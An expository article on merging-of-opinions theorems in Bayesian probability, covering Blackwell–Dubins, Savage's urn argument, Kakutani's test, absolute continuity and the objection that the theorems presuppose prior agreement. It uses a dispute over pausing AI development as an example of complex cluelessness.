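# Merging-of-opinions theorems and whether inquiry resolves long-run disagreement

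## Learning from shared evidence and disputes about the far future

Merging-of-opinions theorems are results in probability theory that give conditions under which people's initial differences of opinion shrink toward zero as their shared evidence grows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of them in 1962. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have extended it and argued about what it shows ever since.

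The theorems matter because of a worry about Bayesianism, the view that a rational person's opinions take the form of probabilities and change by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. On the subjective version of that view, a probability measures how confident a particular person is. The laws of probability require the person's opinions to fit together, but they put few limits on the opinions the person starts with. So two people can study the same facts, make no mistake, and reach different answers. The worry is that there may be no reason to expect them ever to agree, or for anyone else to treat their conclusions as objective.

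Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, trace the prominence of merging theorems to this worry. They cite the psychologists and statisticians Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who suggested in 1963 that the approximate merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier wanted a method of inquiry that would bring every inquirer to the same final conclusion. Nielsen and Stewart think many people now expect too much of inquiry, and they reject the general thesis that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements.

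### One coin, two observers

*Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the quantitative economics teaching site QuantEcon, describes two observers who watch the same tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Before the first toss, the skeptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 (about 0.11), while the optimist gives it 8/9 (about 0.89). Each spreads some probability over every value between 0 and 1 for the coin's chance of heads, but the skeptic puts most of it near 0 and the optimist puts most of it near 1.

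These opening opinions are the observers' priors. A posterior is an opinion held after learning some evidence, and conditionalization is the rule for getting from prior to posterior. It sets the new probability of A after learning E equal to the old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Suppose the first toss lands heads. The skeptic had given that result a probability of 1/9, and heads on both of the first two tosses a probability of 1/45, so the skeptic's probability for heads on the second toss becomes 1/45 divided by 1/9, or 0.2. By the same calculation, the optimist's becomes 0.9. The gap between them has narrowed from 0.78 to 0.70. After n tosses with k heads, the skeptic's probability for heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). The difference is 7/(n + 9), which shrinks with each toss, however the coin lands.

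The tosses form an evidence stream, a sequence of observations that all parties receive one after another. A complete history is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. A null set is a set of possible histories to which a person gives probability zero. Someone who takes the coin to be fair and the tosses to be independent gives every infinite sequence probability zero, because each further toss halves the probability. Yet one of those sequences will occur. Nielsen and Stewart use this case to warn against reading probability zero as certainty that something will not happen. The same caution applies to "almost surely", which means with probability one according to a stated probability measure. A claim that holds almost surely can still fail in some possible histories, and the phrase has no definite meaning unless we know whose measure it refers to.

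One person's probabilities, P, are absolutely continuous with respect to another's, Q, when P gives probability zero to every event that Q does. The skeptic and the optimist disagree widely, but each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other because they give probability zero to the same events. A dogmatist who is certain that the coin is fair gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads lying between 60 and 70 percent. The skeptic gives this a positive probability, so the skeptic is not absolutely continuous with respect to the dogmatist.

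Absolute continuity can also hold in only one direction. A waverer might give probability one half to the coin's being exactly fair and spread the other half as the skeptic does. The dogmatist is absolutely continuous with respect to the waverer, because the waverer gives a fair coin positive probability, but the waverer is not absolutely continuous with respect to the dogmatist. Absolute continuity does not depend on how close two opinions look. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it fails if one person gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but can hold if they give it 0.01 and 0.99.

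A separate measure of closeness, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any single event. It runs from 0 to 1. The skeptic and the optimist start 0.99 apart. They disagree most about the event that heads will come up less than half the time in the long run, which the skeptic gives a probability of 255/256 and the optimist 1/256.

### Agreement, forecasts and truth

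People often run together three things that the coin keeps apart: agreeing with each other, agreeing on forecasts, and being right.

Two people's opinions merge when the total variation distance between their opinions about the whole future goes to zero. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, if one person's opinions are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, the first person assigns probability 1 to merging. Weak merging requires only that their forecasts of the next few observations converge. QuantEcon simulated two observers watching a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance was still 0.23. They would have offered nearly the same odds on toss 601 while holding noticeably different opinions about the coin's long-run behavior.

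Both gaps eventually close for the skeptic and the optimist. The theorem does not cover this coin, because both observers gave probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 65 percent, but QuantEcon uses a different result to show that they merge. Other pairs come to make nearly the same short-run forecasts but never merge. One such pair is the skeptic and someone who is certain from the start, and correct, that the bias is exactly 0.65. The skeptic's forecasts approach 0.65, and the two soon give almost the same odds for the next toss or the next ten. But the skeptic still gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65, while the other observer gives it probability one. No finite run of tosses changes either number, so the total variation distance between their beliefs about the whole future stays at 1.

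People can agree and still be wrong. Two dogmatists who are both certain that the coin is fair agree perfectly before the first toss, and if they watch the 65 percent coin, they will keep agreeing on a forecast of 0.5 for as long as they watch. A separate theorem, which Nielsen and Stewart state for complete evidence, concerns truth rather than agreement. Evidence is complete if the whole stream settles every question under dispute. A Bayesian who expects such evidence gives probability one to her own posteriors converging to the truth. The theorem describes only what she expects, so each dogmatist satisfies it too, because he is certain that the coin is fair and therefore certain that he will end up right about it.

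### A one-year pause

The disputes that most need resolving are rarely about coin tosses. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI development among forecasters, activists and people who give great weight to the long-run future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

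The question has since become more practical. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the field to slow down but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by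 negotiations over an international slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the negotiations fail, Lifland wants development to resume as slowly as it can without China winning. Lifland thinks getting the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow.

The two are arguing about slightly different policies, so the theorems are easier to test on a simpler case. Suppose two informed people disagree about whether a one-year pause in training the most capable AI systems would make the far future better or worse. They have read the same papers and agree on what would make a future good. The example assumes shared values because merging theorems apply only to disagreements about probabilities.

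They disagree about the pause's far-future sign, which is whether the pause makes the total long-run outcome better or worse. Most of what Amodei and Lifland discuss is a different kind of question. Lifland estimates, for example, that a six-week delay to one pre-training run pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days. That claim is about the next few years, and two people could accept it and every other forecast like it but still disagree about the sign.

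*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the main reasons for and against a pause. A pause gives safety research time to catch up and gives governments and the public time to prepare. But reckless developers may ignore it, and work that piles up during the pause may come out all at once when it ends, leaving less time to handle it carefully. The essay replies to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that unawareness leaves neither option better justified. Unawareness here means that people have not conceived of many of the possible consequences, or have conceived of them only in crude groups. The essay proposes comparing the worst case under each option, but this also produces a tie on the pause.

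### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, which means having no justified view of which of two actions has the better total consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes two kinds and finds only one of them troubling.

The simple kind of cluelessness can arise with almost any action. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and of the journeys of anyone they delay. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is very likely to change which child is conceived. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it over the centuries, is then an effect of stopping. These effects partly cancel out, but the remainder tends to grow as they accumulate, as in a random walk. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit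 with equal chance, the expected size of the total rises with the square root of the number of effects, so ten thousand of them leave a net difference of about eighty units, up or down. The benefit of one safe crossing is tiny by comparison. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping has the better actual consequences.

She does not think this should worry anyone deciding what to do, because decisions rest on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel exactly when we compare the expected values of helping and not helping.

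The philosopher James Lenman had objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where the evidence favors neither side, and that the principle is false. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. If we know nothing about a book's color, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colors gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts the contradiction but thinks it shows only that the principle needs restricting. She thinks some restricted version clearly holds for paired stories about the old lady.

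Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But the nets also change the size of the population, because those children grow up and have children of their own, and because lower child mortality affects how many children other families have. The effects on other people may well outweigh the benefit to the children saved. Whether those effects are good or bad depends on arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation. These arguments are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires assigning a probability of 50 percent to each side just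 because the debate is inconclusive.

The pause dispute fits this second pattern. One side argues that safety researchers need time, and the other argues that reckless developers would use that time. These arguments differ in kind, and neither has a counterpart that cancels it. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. That would make the old lady's case harder, but it would not make the pause dispute any easier.

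Greaves is tentative about how serious the complex problem is. Choosing a career, having children and going to war all have the same structure, and most people manage to decide such things without feeling paralyzed. She also takes seriously the orthodox Bayesian reply that there is no special problem, because each person settles on some probabilities, computes expected values and acts. If that is right, the two people in the pause case may both be reasoning well. They disagree about whether the pause is good because they have different priors, as the skeptic and the optimist did before the first toss.

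*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another Forum essay, distinguishes between a hard question on which someone has not yet reached a conclusion and the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgment on it, however carefully they investigated. Anyone who hopes that further research will show whether a pause helps or harms the far future assumes that disputes like this one are of the first kind, so that evidence could eventually resolve them.

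## The view that shared evidence brings agreement

Peirce came to his demand for a common conclusion by asking what could settle people's beliefs for good. He observed that an institution cannot do this by authority, because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. On the remaining subjects, people believe whatever their circumstances lead them to believe. Those beliefs stay settled until people meet another community and see that its different beliefs also came from accidents of upbringing, which makes them doubt their own. Peirce concluded that a satisfactory method must give a result that does not depend on such accidents, and he took this to be the method of science.

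Subjective Bayesians who take the optimistic view think that conditionalization can be such a method when people share enough evidence.

### An urn with two possible mixtures

The statistician Savage (1972) gave the simplest version of the argument in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He considered a finite list of rival hypotheses, but two hypotheses about an urn are enough to follow the reasoning.

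An urn holds red and white balls, and everyone agrees that either 60 percent or 40 percent of them are red. Someone draws a ball, shows it to everybody, puts it back and mixes the balls before drawing again. A believer gives the 60 percent hypothesis a probability of 0.99, and a doubter gives it 0.01.

Odds are easier to work with here than probabilities. The believer's odds on the 60 percent hypothesis are 99 to 1, and the doubter's are 1 to 99. When either of them conditionalizes on a draw, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the draw if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A red ball has a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each red draw multiplies both people's odds by 1.5. Each white draw multiplies them by two thirds, which undoes one red draw, so the combined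 effect of the draws depends only on the number of red draws minus the number of white draws.

If the 60 percent hypothesis is true, 100 draws should produce about 60 red balls and 40 white ones, a surplus of 20 red. Both people's odds then grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,325. The believer's odds rise to about 329,000 to 1, a probability of 1.00 to two decimal places. The doubter's odds rise to nearly 34 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The gap between their probabilities falls from 0.98 to 0.03.

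Measured in odds, though, they are no closer than before. The believer's odds are still 9,801 times as high as the doubter's, as they were at the start, because each draw multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. The difference between their log-odds therefore stays at about 9.19 however many balls they see. Their probabilities converge only because both approach 1, where even large differences in odds make almost no difference to the probability. Odds of a thousand to one and of a million to one are less than 0.001 apart as probabilities.

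The constant gap has three consequences. First, if the 100 shared draws split evenly, the believer and the doubter end up back at exactly 0.99 and 0.01. Second, people can move further apart on the way to agreement. Someone who starts at 0.50 is 0.49 away from the doubter, but after a surplus of five red balls the two are at 0.88 and 0.07, which is 0.81 apart. Third, the remaining disagreement can still matter for a decision. With the surplus at 20, the doubter gives the 60 percent hypothesis a 2.9 percent chance of being false, while the believer gives it about three chances in a million. If the loss from acting on the hypothesis when it is false would be a thousand times the gain from acting on it when it is true, the believer should act and the doubter should not.

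Savage proved that this movement toward certainty extends beyond the urn example. The likelihood ratio for a series of draws is a product with one factor per draw, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per draw. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the expected value of a single term. Savage showed that if the hypothesis is true, this expected value is positive unless the rival hypothesis gives every observation the same probability. For the urn it is 0.2 times the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.08 per draw, so the sum eventually outweighs any finite starting disadvantage. Anyone whose prior is strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore expect to become nearly certain of whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who starts at exactly 0 stays there, as Savage noted. Agreement comes much faster if one of the hypotheses rules out some observation. If one mixture included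 a few green balls and the other had none, the first green ball drawn would establish which mixture was in the urn.

Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, identify two kinds of agreement that Savage's result requires. People must give probability zero to the same hypotheses, and they must agree on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, with the observations independent given the hypothesis.

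Agreement on the likelihoods is less demanding than it seems, because of a theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, which Savage explains. Suppose someone thinks that the order of the draws is irrelevant, so that any two series with the same numbers of red and white balls are equally probable. De Finetti proved that this person's opinions about an endless series of draws are exactly those of someone who believes the share of red balls is fixed but unknown, treats the draws as independent given that share, and has a prior over that share. Two people who both judge the order irrelevant therefore agree on the likelihoods and can differ only in their priors over the share, as the skeptic and the optimist did about the coin.

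### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Much real evidence does not resemble independent draws from an urn. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, and scientists rarely have a complete list of hypotheses with agreed likelihoods. Blackwell and Dubins assumed neither independence nor such a list. They started with only two people's probabilities for complete histories.

Call the two people Paula and Quinn, and their probabilities P and Q. Both see the same first n observations and conditionalize on them. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between their opinions about everything still to come. The theorem, as Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, and QuantEcon both state it, is this:

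*If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero as n grows, with Q-probability one.*

"Everything still to come" includes events that no finite number of observations could settle, such as a red ball turning up infinitely often. Paula and Quinn end up assigning close probabilities to all such events at once.

The theorem also needs two technical assumptions. First, each person's conditional opinions must obey the laws of probability, which they can always do when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes. Second, the probabilities must be countably additive, meaning that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage was happy to use countable additivity where it helped, but he left it out of his basic postulates because he knew of no argument that a rational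 person must accept it.

The theorem requires only that Quinn be absolutely continuous with respect to Paula, and it concludes only that Quinn is certain the two of them will merge. Paula need not be certain. In the coin example, the dogmatist is in Quinn's position and gives merging a probability of one. The distance between the dogmatist and the waverer is the probability that the waverer still gives to the coin's being biased, which goes to zero if the coin is fair and to one if it is biased. The waverer therefore gives merging a probability of only one half. If each person is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both are certain that they will merge.

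The one-sided form also applies when Q stands for the real chances that govern the observations instead of a person's opinions. Anyone who gives positive probability to every event that has a positive chance of happening will then, with chance one, come to forecast the whole future almost as well as someone who knew the chances. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) say that a single opinion P has the Blackwell–Dubins property if it merges with every Q that is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

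Absolute continuity, the theorem's main condition, is necessary for merging as well as sufficient, so a weaker condition would not guarantee merging. Stewart and Nielsen cite a 1994 proof of this by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

### Why the opinions merge

An example with decimal digits shows most of the proof. Paula and Quinn know that a number lies between 0 and 1, and they learn its digits one at a time. Paula thinks all such numbers are equally likely, so she gives every digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1, whatever came before. Quinn thinks larger numbers are more likely, and for any x between 0 and 1, Quinn's probability that the number is below x is x squared. They disagree most about whether the number is below one half. Paula's probability for this is 0.5 and Quinn's is 0.25, so the distance between them starts at 0.25.

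Suppose the digits begin 3, 1, 4. Quinn still favors larger numbers, but the number now lies between 0.314 and 0.315, and the preference hardly matters over such a short interval. The distance has fallen to about 0.0004. Blackwell proved a result about such digits in 1957, and he and Dubins then set out to generalize it.

QuantEcon's version of the general proof uses a likelihood ratio, with the two people's opinions as rival hypotheses about the observations. The ratio, Zₙ, is the probability that Quinn gave in advance to the first n observations, divided by the probability that Paula gave them. Quinn had given a first digit of 3 a probability of 0.07 and Paula had given it 0.1, so Z₁ is 0.7.

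The proof first shows that this ratio approaches a limit. From Paula's point of view, the ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. After the digit 3, the ten possible next values run from 0.61 to 0.79, and their average is 0.70. The same holds for any kind of observation. An observation x multiplies the ratio by Q(x)/P(x), and Paula expects x with probability P(x), so her average multiplier is the sum of all the Q(x), which is 1. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero approaches a finite limit with probability one. A martingale behaves like a price in a fair game. If the price kept crossing back and forth between two levels forever, a gambler could make unlimited profits by buying at the lower level and selling at the higher one, which is impossible in a fair game. The ratio's limit is written Z, and in the digits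 case it is twice the number.

Absolute continuity guarantees that Z captures the whole difference between the two people. To recover Quinn's probability for any event, we weight each history in the event by its value of Z and then add up using Paula's probabilities. After n observations, Quinn's opinion about the rest of the history is Paula's opinion reweighted by Z/Zₙ. If that weight were 1 for every remaining history, they would agree completely. The total variation distance is half of Paula's expected gap between the weight and 1, which gives

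dₙ = (Paula's expectation of |Z − Zₙ| after n observations) / (2Zₙ).

After the digits 3, 1, 4, the ratio Zₙ is 0.629, and Z lies between 0.628 and 0.630, on average 0.0005 from Zₙ. Dividing 0.0005 by twice 0.629 gives the distance, about 0.0004.

It remains to show that the numerator of this fraction goes to zero while the denominator does not. The denominator approaches 2Z, so it goes to zero only if Z is zero. Quinn gives that event probability zero, because every history in it has weight zero after reweighting by Z.

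Showing that the top of the fraction goes to zero takes more care. Although Zₙ approaches Z, Paula's expectation of the gap between them could stay large if histories with tiny probabilities had enormous values of Z. The proof therefore splits Z into the part up to some large cap M and any excess above M. The gap for the capped part never exceeds M and shrinks to zero, so Paula's expectation of it also shrinks to zero. The excess adds, in the limit, at most twice its own value. On any history where Z is finite, setting M above Z leaves no excess. The top of the fraction therefore goes to zero, and so does dₙ, except on histories that Quinn gives a combined probability of zero.

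### Richer hypotheses, nearer forecasts and uncertain evidence

Later theorems extend the result to other kinds of learning. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved one for sentences in a formal language that includes arithmetic and terms for observable things. The hypotheses can be general laws or more complicated claims, such as that every draw is eventually followed by a red one. They resemble scientific theories much more than a list of urn mixtures does. The evidence is the truth or falsity of simple sentences, learned one at a time. If that evidence is complete, and two people give probability zero to the same sentences, their probabilities for all sentences in the language almost surely converge.

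Kalai and Lehrer separated weak merging from the stronger kind because many people need only good forecasts of the near future. For example, players in a repeated game who care less about rewards the longer they have to wait need only predict each other's next several moves accurately. According to Noguchi (2015), weak merging is enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and most research since that discovery has concentrated on weak merging. Weak merging can hold where absolute continuity fails, as it did for the skeptic and the observer who knew the coin's exact bias.

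All these theorems assume that people learn their evidence with certainty, but often they do not. Suppose the light is poor, and after a draw the believer and the doubter each assign a probability of only 0.8 to the ball being red. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. Each person works out the hypothesis's probability if the ball were certainly red and if it were certainly white, then averages the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The doubter's probability for the 60 percent hypothesis rises from 0.0100 to 0.0133, whereas a clear view of a red ball would have raised it to 0.0149.

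In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) finds that whether people who learn in this way still merge depends on what they share. In a hard shift, the experience fixes the new probability of red, so both people adopt the same figure, such as 0.8. Huttegger extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to this kind of learning. According to Stewart and Nielsen, the extension needs two conditions besides absolute continuity. People's present probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, and events with very small prior probabilities must not acquire large ones.

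In a soft shift, the experience determines only the factor by which both people multiply their own odds on red. The believer had put the probability of a red ball at about 0.60 and the doubter at about 0.40. If a dim glimpse multiplies both people's odds by four, their probabilities rise to 0.86 and 0.73, and they still disagree about the color of a ball they have both just seen. Huttegger proves that opinions do not generally merge when people learn through soft shifts. He expects consensus in important special cases and lasting rational disagreement in many others, so his work supports the optimistic view only where people can agree on what they observed.

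Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, drops the assumption of absolute continuity. Two forecasters repeatedly publish probabilities for the whole future. They need not have priors or conditionalize. A third player, Sceptic, starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and bets at the prices their probabilities imply, without going into debt. A forecaster's predictions fail the test if Sceptic becomes very rich by betting against them. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts come together in total variation or Sceptic's capital against at least one of the forecasters grows without limit.

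The urn shows how the strategy works. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 60 percent of the balls are red and the other is certain that 40 percent are. They will never merge, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to them because each gives probability zero to what the other is sure of. Sceptic can place bets so that each red ball multiplies the capital against the 60 percent forecaster by 5/6 and the capital against the 40 percent forecaster by 5/4, and each white ball swaps these factors. Each forecaster considers the bets they accept fair. Whichever color comes up, the product of Sceptic's two capitals grows by a factor of 25/24. After 100 draws the product is about 59, whatever colors were drawn. If 60 of those draws were red, Sceptic has about 444 units against the 40 percent forecaster and 0.13 against the other. Sceptic can find a pair of bets like this whenever two forecasts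 are more than some fixed distance apart, so forecasters who keep disagreeing by that much cannot both pass the test.

Like Huttegger's theorem, Vovk's does not guarantee agreement if the forecasters never learn any outcomes for certain. They can keep different forecasts forever while Sceptic wins nothing from either. For uncertain evidence, Vovk has to assume that their probabilities for each finite stretch of observations converge in order to prove that their opinions about the whole future converge too.

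Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem concerns the opposite situation, in which people share a prior but have private evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) proves that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), those posteriors must be equal.

### What holders of the view conclude about science

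Vovk connects his theorem to Peirce's remark that "the settlement of opinion is the sole end of inquiry". Peirce took the truth to be the point on which different opinions converge, while others take it to be agreement with reality. Vovk argues that, for forecasters who see the outcomes, a version of agreement with reality implies a version of convergence, because any two forecasters who keep passing tests against reality must end up agreeing.

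Savage was answering people who thought that science needed something firmer than personal opinion. Many of them held that scientists find out what is probably true by using criteria that all reasonable people accept. Some thought that probability is a physical property like length, so two reasonable people who have made the right observations must agree on a coin's chance of heads, just as they must agree on the length of a stick they have measured. Savage replied that the personal view already includes every universally acceptable criterion he knew of, and that he would welcome any others. These criteria do not guarantee agreement, but that did not distress him, because he thought that at least some of the disagreement we see does not come from dishonesty, mistakes in reasoning or poor communication.

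He thought scientists could reach agreement in two ways without a rule that imposed it. One was through the evidence itself, as with the urn. The other was to start from things that people with very different opinions already agree on, such as the behavior of well-made dice and tables of random numbers. Experimenters who use such devices to decide, for example, which patients get a treatment can extend that agreement to questions people care about more.

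Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, brought this outlook to psychologists. They define statistical inference as the revision of ideally consistent people's opinions in the light of evidence, and they give the approximate merging of those opinions as one reason people call research objective. Schervish and Seidenfeld also present their results as a defense of the personal view. Parmigiani's 2012 lecture, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized the 1962 paper in one line: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." "Not too opinionated" must mean absolute continuity here, since the believer and the doubter both have very strong opinions and still come to agree.

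Many people outside science seem to rely on a similar hope. Nielsen and Stewart call it the optimistic thesis about learning. They reject it, but they think it is hard to explain without cynicism why people argue, campaign or mediate if they do not believe something like it. The thesis also underlies the common view that people should become less confident when they learn that someone equally capable disagrees with them. If two people could share all their evidence, reason perfectly and still differ, it is unclear why the difference alone should worry either of them.

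Savage himself made a weaker claim, that evidence makes people's opinions similar but not identical. He was answering critics who argued that if experience leads everyone to a common opinion, then that opinion is the only proper subject of a scientific theory of probability. He added that for almost any program of observations fixed in advance, however long, there are pairs of people who should not be expected to end up close to agreement, even though neither is extreme in any precise sense. A hundred draws were enough to bring the believer and the doubter close together, but someone who had started by giving the 60 percent hypothesis one chance in a billion would have given it only about three chances in a million after the same draws.

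## The view that the theorems presuppose the agreement they promise

A deeper objection than Savage's is about what people must share before any evidence arrives. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires absolute continuity, and Nielsen and Stewart object that this condition already assumes "a great deal of agreement". Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), who extend the theorem in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, similarly treat absolute continuity as one of several senses in which two people can agree before they observe anything. If the objection is right, the theorem gives people who start without such agreement no reason to expect it later.

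### Two people certain of different coins

QuantEcon gives the simplest case in which opinions fail to merge. One person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75 percent of the time. Suppose they watch 500 tosses and see 375 heads. The first considers this an astonishing but possible run of luck and still gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.30, while the second still gives it 0.75.

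Their predictions differ more the further ahead they look. For the next toss, the total variation distance between them is 0.45. For the next ten tosses it is 0.87, because the second person gives six or more heads a probability of 0.92 and the first gives it 0.05. For the whole future it is 1, and it stays at 1 however many tosses they see. This is because the first person gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 75 percent, the second gives it probability one, and conditionalization never changes a zero or a one. Mathematicians call two opinions mutually singular when, as here, one person gives probability one to something to which the other gives probability zero.

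### Why open-mindedness is not enough

*Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussions, describes the theorem's condition as a requirement that prior beliefs be "non-dogmatic". On that reading, these two would be dogmatists, and the theorem would require only that people keep an open mind.

That is correct when the possibilities can be listed. If six horses are running, anyone can give each of them some chance of winning, and if two people do so, their probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. The same is true of an endless list, because a person can give probability 1/2 to the first item, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on.

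But no list, even an endless one, contains all the infinite sequences of heads and tails. At most one sequence can have a probability above 1/2, at most nine above 1/10, and at most 99 above 1/100, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Continuing in this way lists every sequence with a positive probability. The rest, which are nearly all of them, have probability zero. In a 1999 paper that Nielsen and Stewart quote, the economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico concluded that absolute continuity seems attractive when the possibilities form a list, because there it excludes only dogmatism, but that it is a mistake to extend that intuition to cases where everyone must give some events probability zero.

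So everyone has null sets, and merging depends on whether people's null sets match. Even very open-minded people can have different ones. Suppose one person is certain that the coin's chance of heads is a fraction, such as 1/2 or 13/20, and gives every fraction between 0 and 1 a little probability. Another spreads probability evenly over all the numbers between 0 and 1. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, and neither excludes any range of biases, however narrow. Both learn from the share of heads, so their forecasts for the next toss converge. But the second person gives probability zero to the long-run share being a fraction, because the fractions form a list and each one on it has probability zero. The first remains certain that it will be a fraction, so the distance between their opinions stays at 1 however many tosses they see.

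No prior merges with everyone else's, so nobody can avoid the problem by choosing a sufficiently open-minded one. Suppose that for each number between 0 and 1, there is a person who is certain that it is the coin's bias. A prior that merged with all these people would have to give each of those biases a positive probability, which the counting argument shows is impossible. Nielsen and Stewart point out that when the space of possibilities is this large, there is no single measure with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous. They conclude that rationality cannot require absolute continuity, since there is no principled way to decide whose null sets a person ought to match.

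Two people can also each be compatible with the same third person without being compatible with each other. Someone who gives probability one half to a bias of 30 percent and one half to a bias of 75 percent is compatible with both of the people in QuantEcon's example, because each of them is absolutely continuous with respect to her. The two are still mutually singular. Nielsen and Stewart also consider whether some further rule of rationality might make people's null sets agree. The best-known candidate is the Principal Principle, under which people who know an event's objective chance should adopt it as their own probability. In most cases this settles only a small part of a person's opinions, so null sets can still easily differ.

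### Small differences that add up

The disagreement between 30 and 75 percent is large, and the one about fractions is unusual. But a theorem the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 shows that an ordinary and very slight disagreement can have the same effect.

QuantEcon applies it to an endless series of measurements. Two people expect each measurement to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. One thinks every curve is centered on 0, while the other thinks the m-th curve is centered slightly above 0, by an amount that shrinks as m grows. A bell curve gives some probability to every range of values, so the two agree about which finite histories are possible.

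Kakutani's test starts from the overlap between two people's forecasts for a single observation, called the Hellinger affinity. To calculate it, one multiplies the two probability densities at each value, takes the square root, and integrates over all values. The affinity is 1 for identical forecasts and 0 for forecasts with nothing in common. For two of these bell curves with centers μ apart, it is e^(−μ²/8). The test then multiplies the affinities for all the observations. Kakutani assumed that the observations are independent and that, for each one, the two people agree about what is possible. Under these assumptions, either the product is positive, in which case the two people's forecasts for the whole sequence are absolutely continuous with respect to each other and merge, or it is zero, in which case they are mutually singular.

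For the bell curves, the product is e raised to minus one eighth of the sum of the squared gaps between centers, so it is positive exactly when that sum is finite. The table compares two ways the gap might shrink.

| Gap at the m-th measurement | Sum of squared gaps | Distance for the next measurement, after 100 | Distance for the whole future, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/m | about 6.6 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
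| 2/√m | infinite | 0.08 | 1 |

With a gap of 2/√m, the two people's opinions merge weakly but never merge. They have nearly the same forecast for measurement 101, and their forecasts for single measurements keep getting closer. But the slight differences all point the same way, so they add up over a long enough stretch. For measurements 101 to 4,700 taken together, the distance is already about 0.95.

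Each person thinks the measurements are independent, so neither learns anything from them. Their short-run forecasts converge only because the second person expected the gap to shrink. The example shows that agreeing on which finite histories are possible is not enough for merging, but it does not describe people whom evidence has failed to persuade.

### Why nothing weaker guarantees merging

In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) call absolute continuity "(essentially) necessary" for merging. They prove that if Paula gives every finite history a positive probability and her probabilities merge with Quinn's, then Quinn's must be absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

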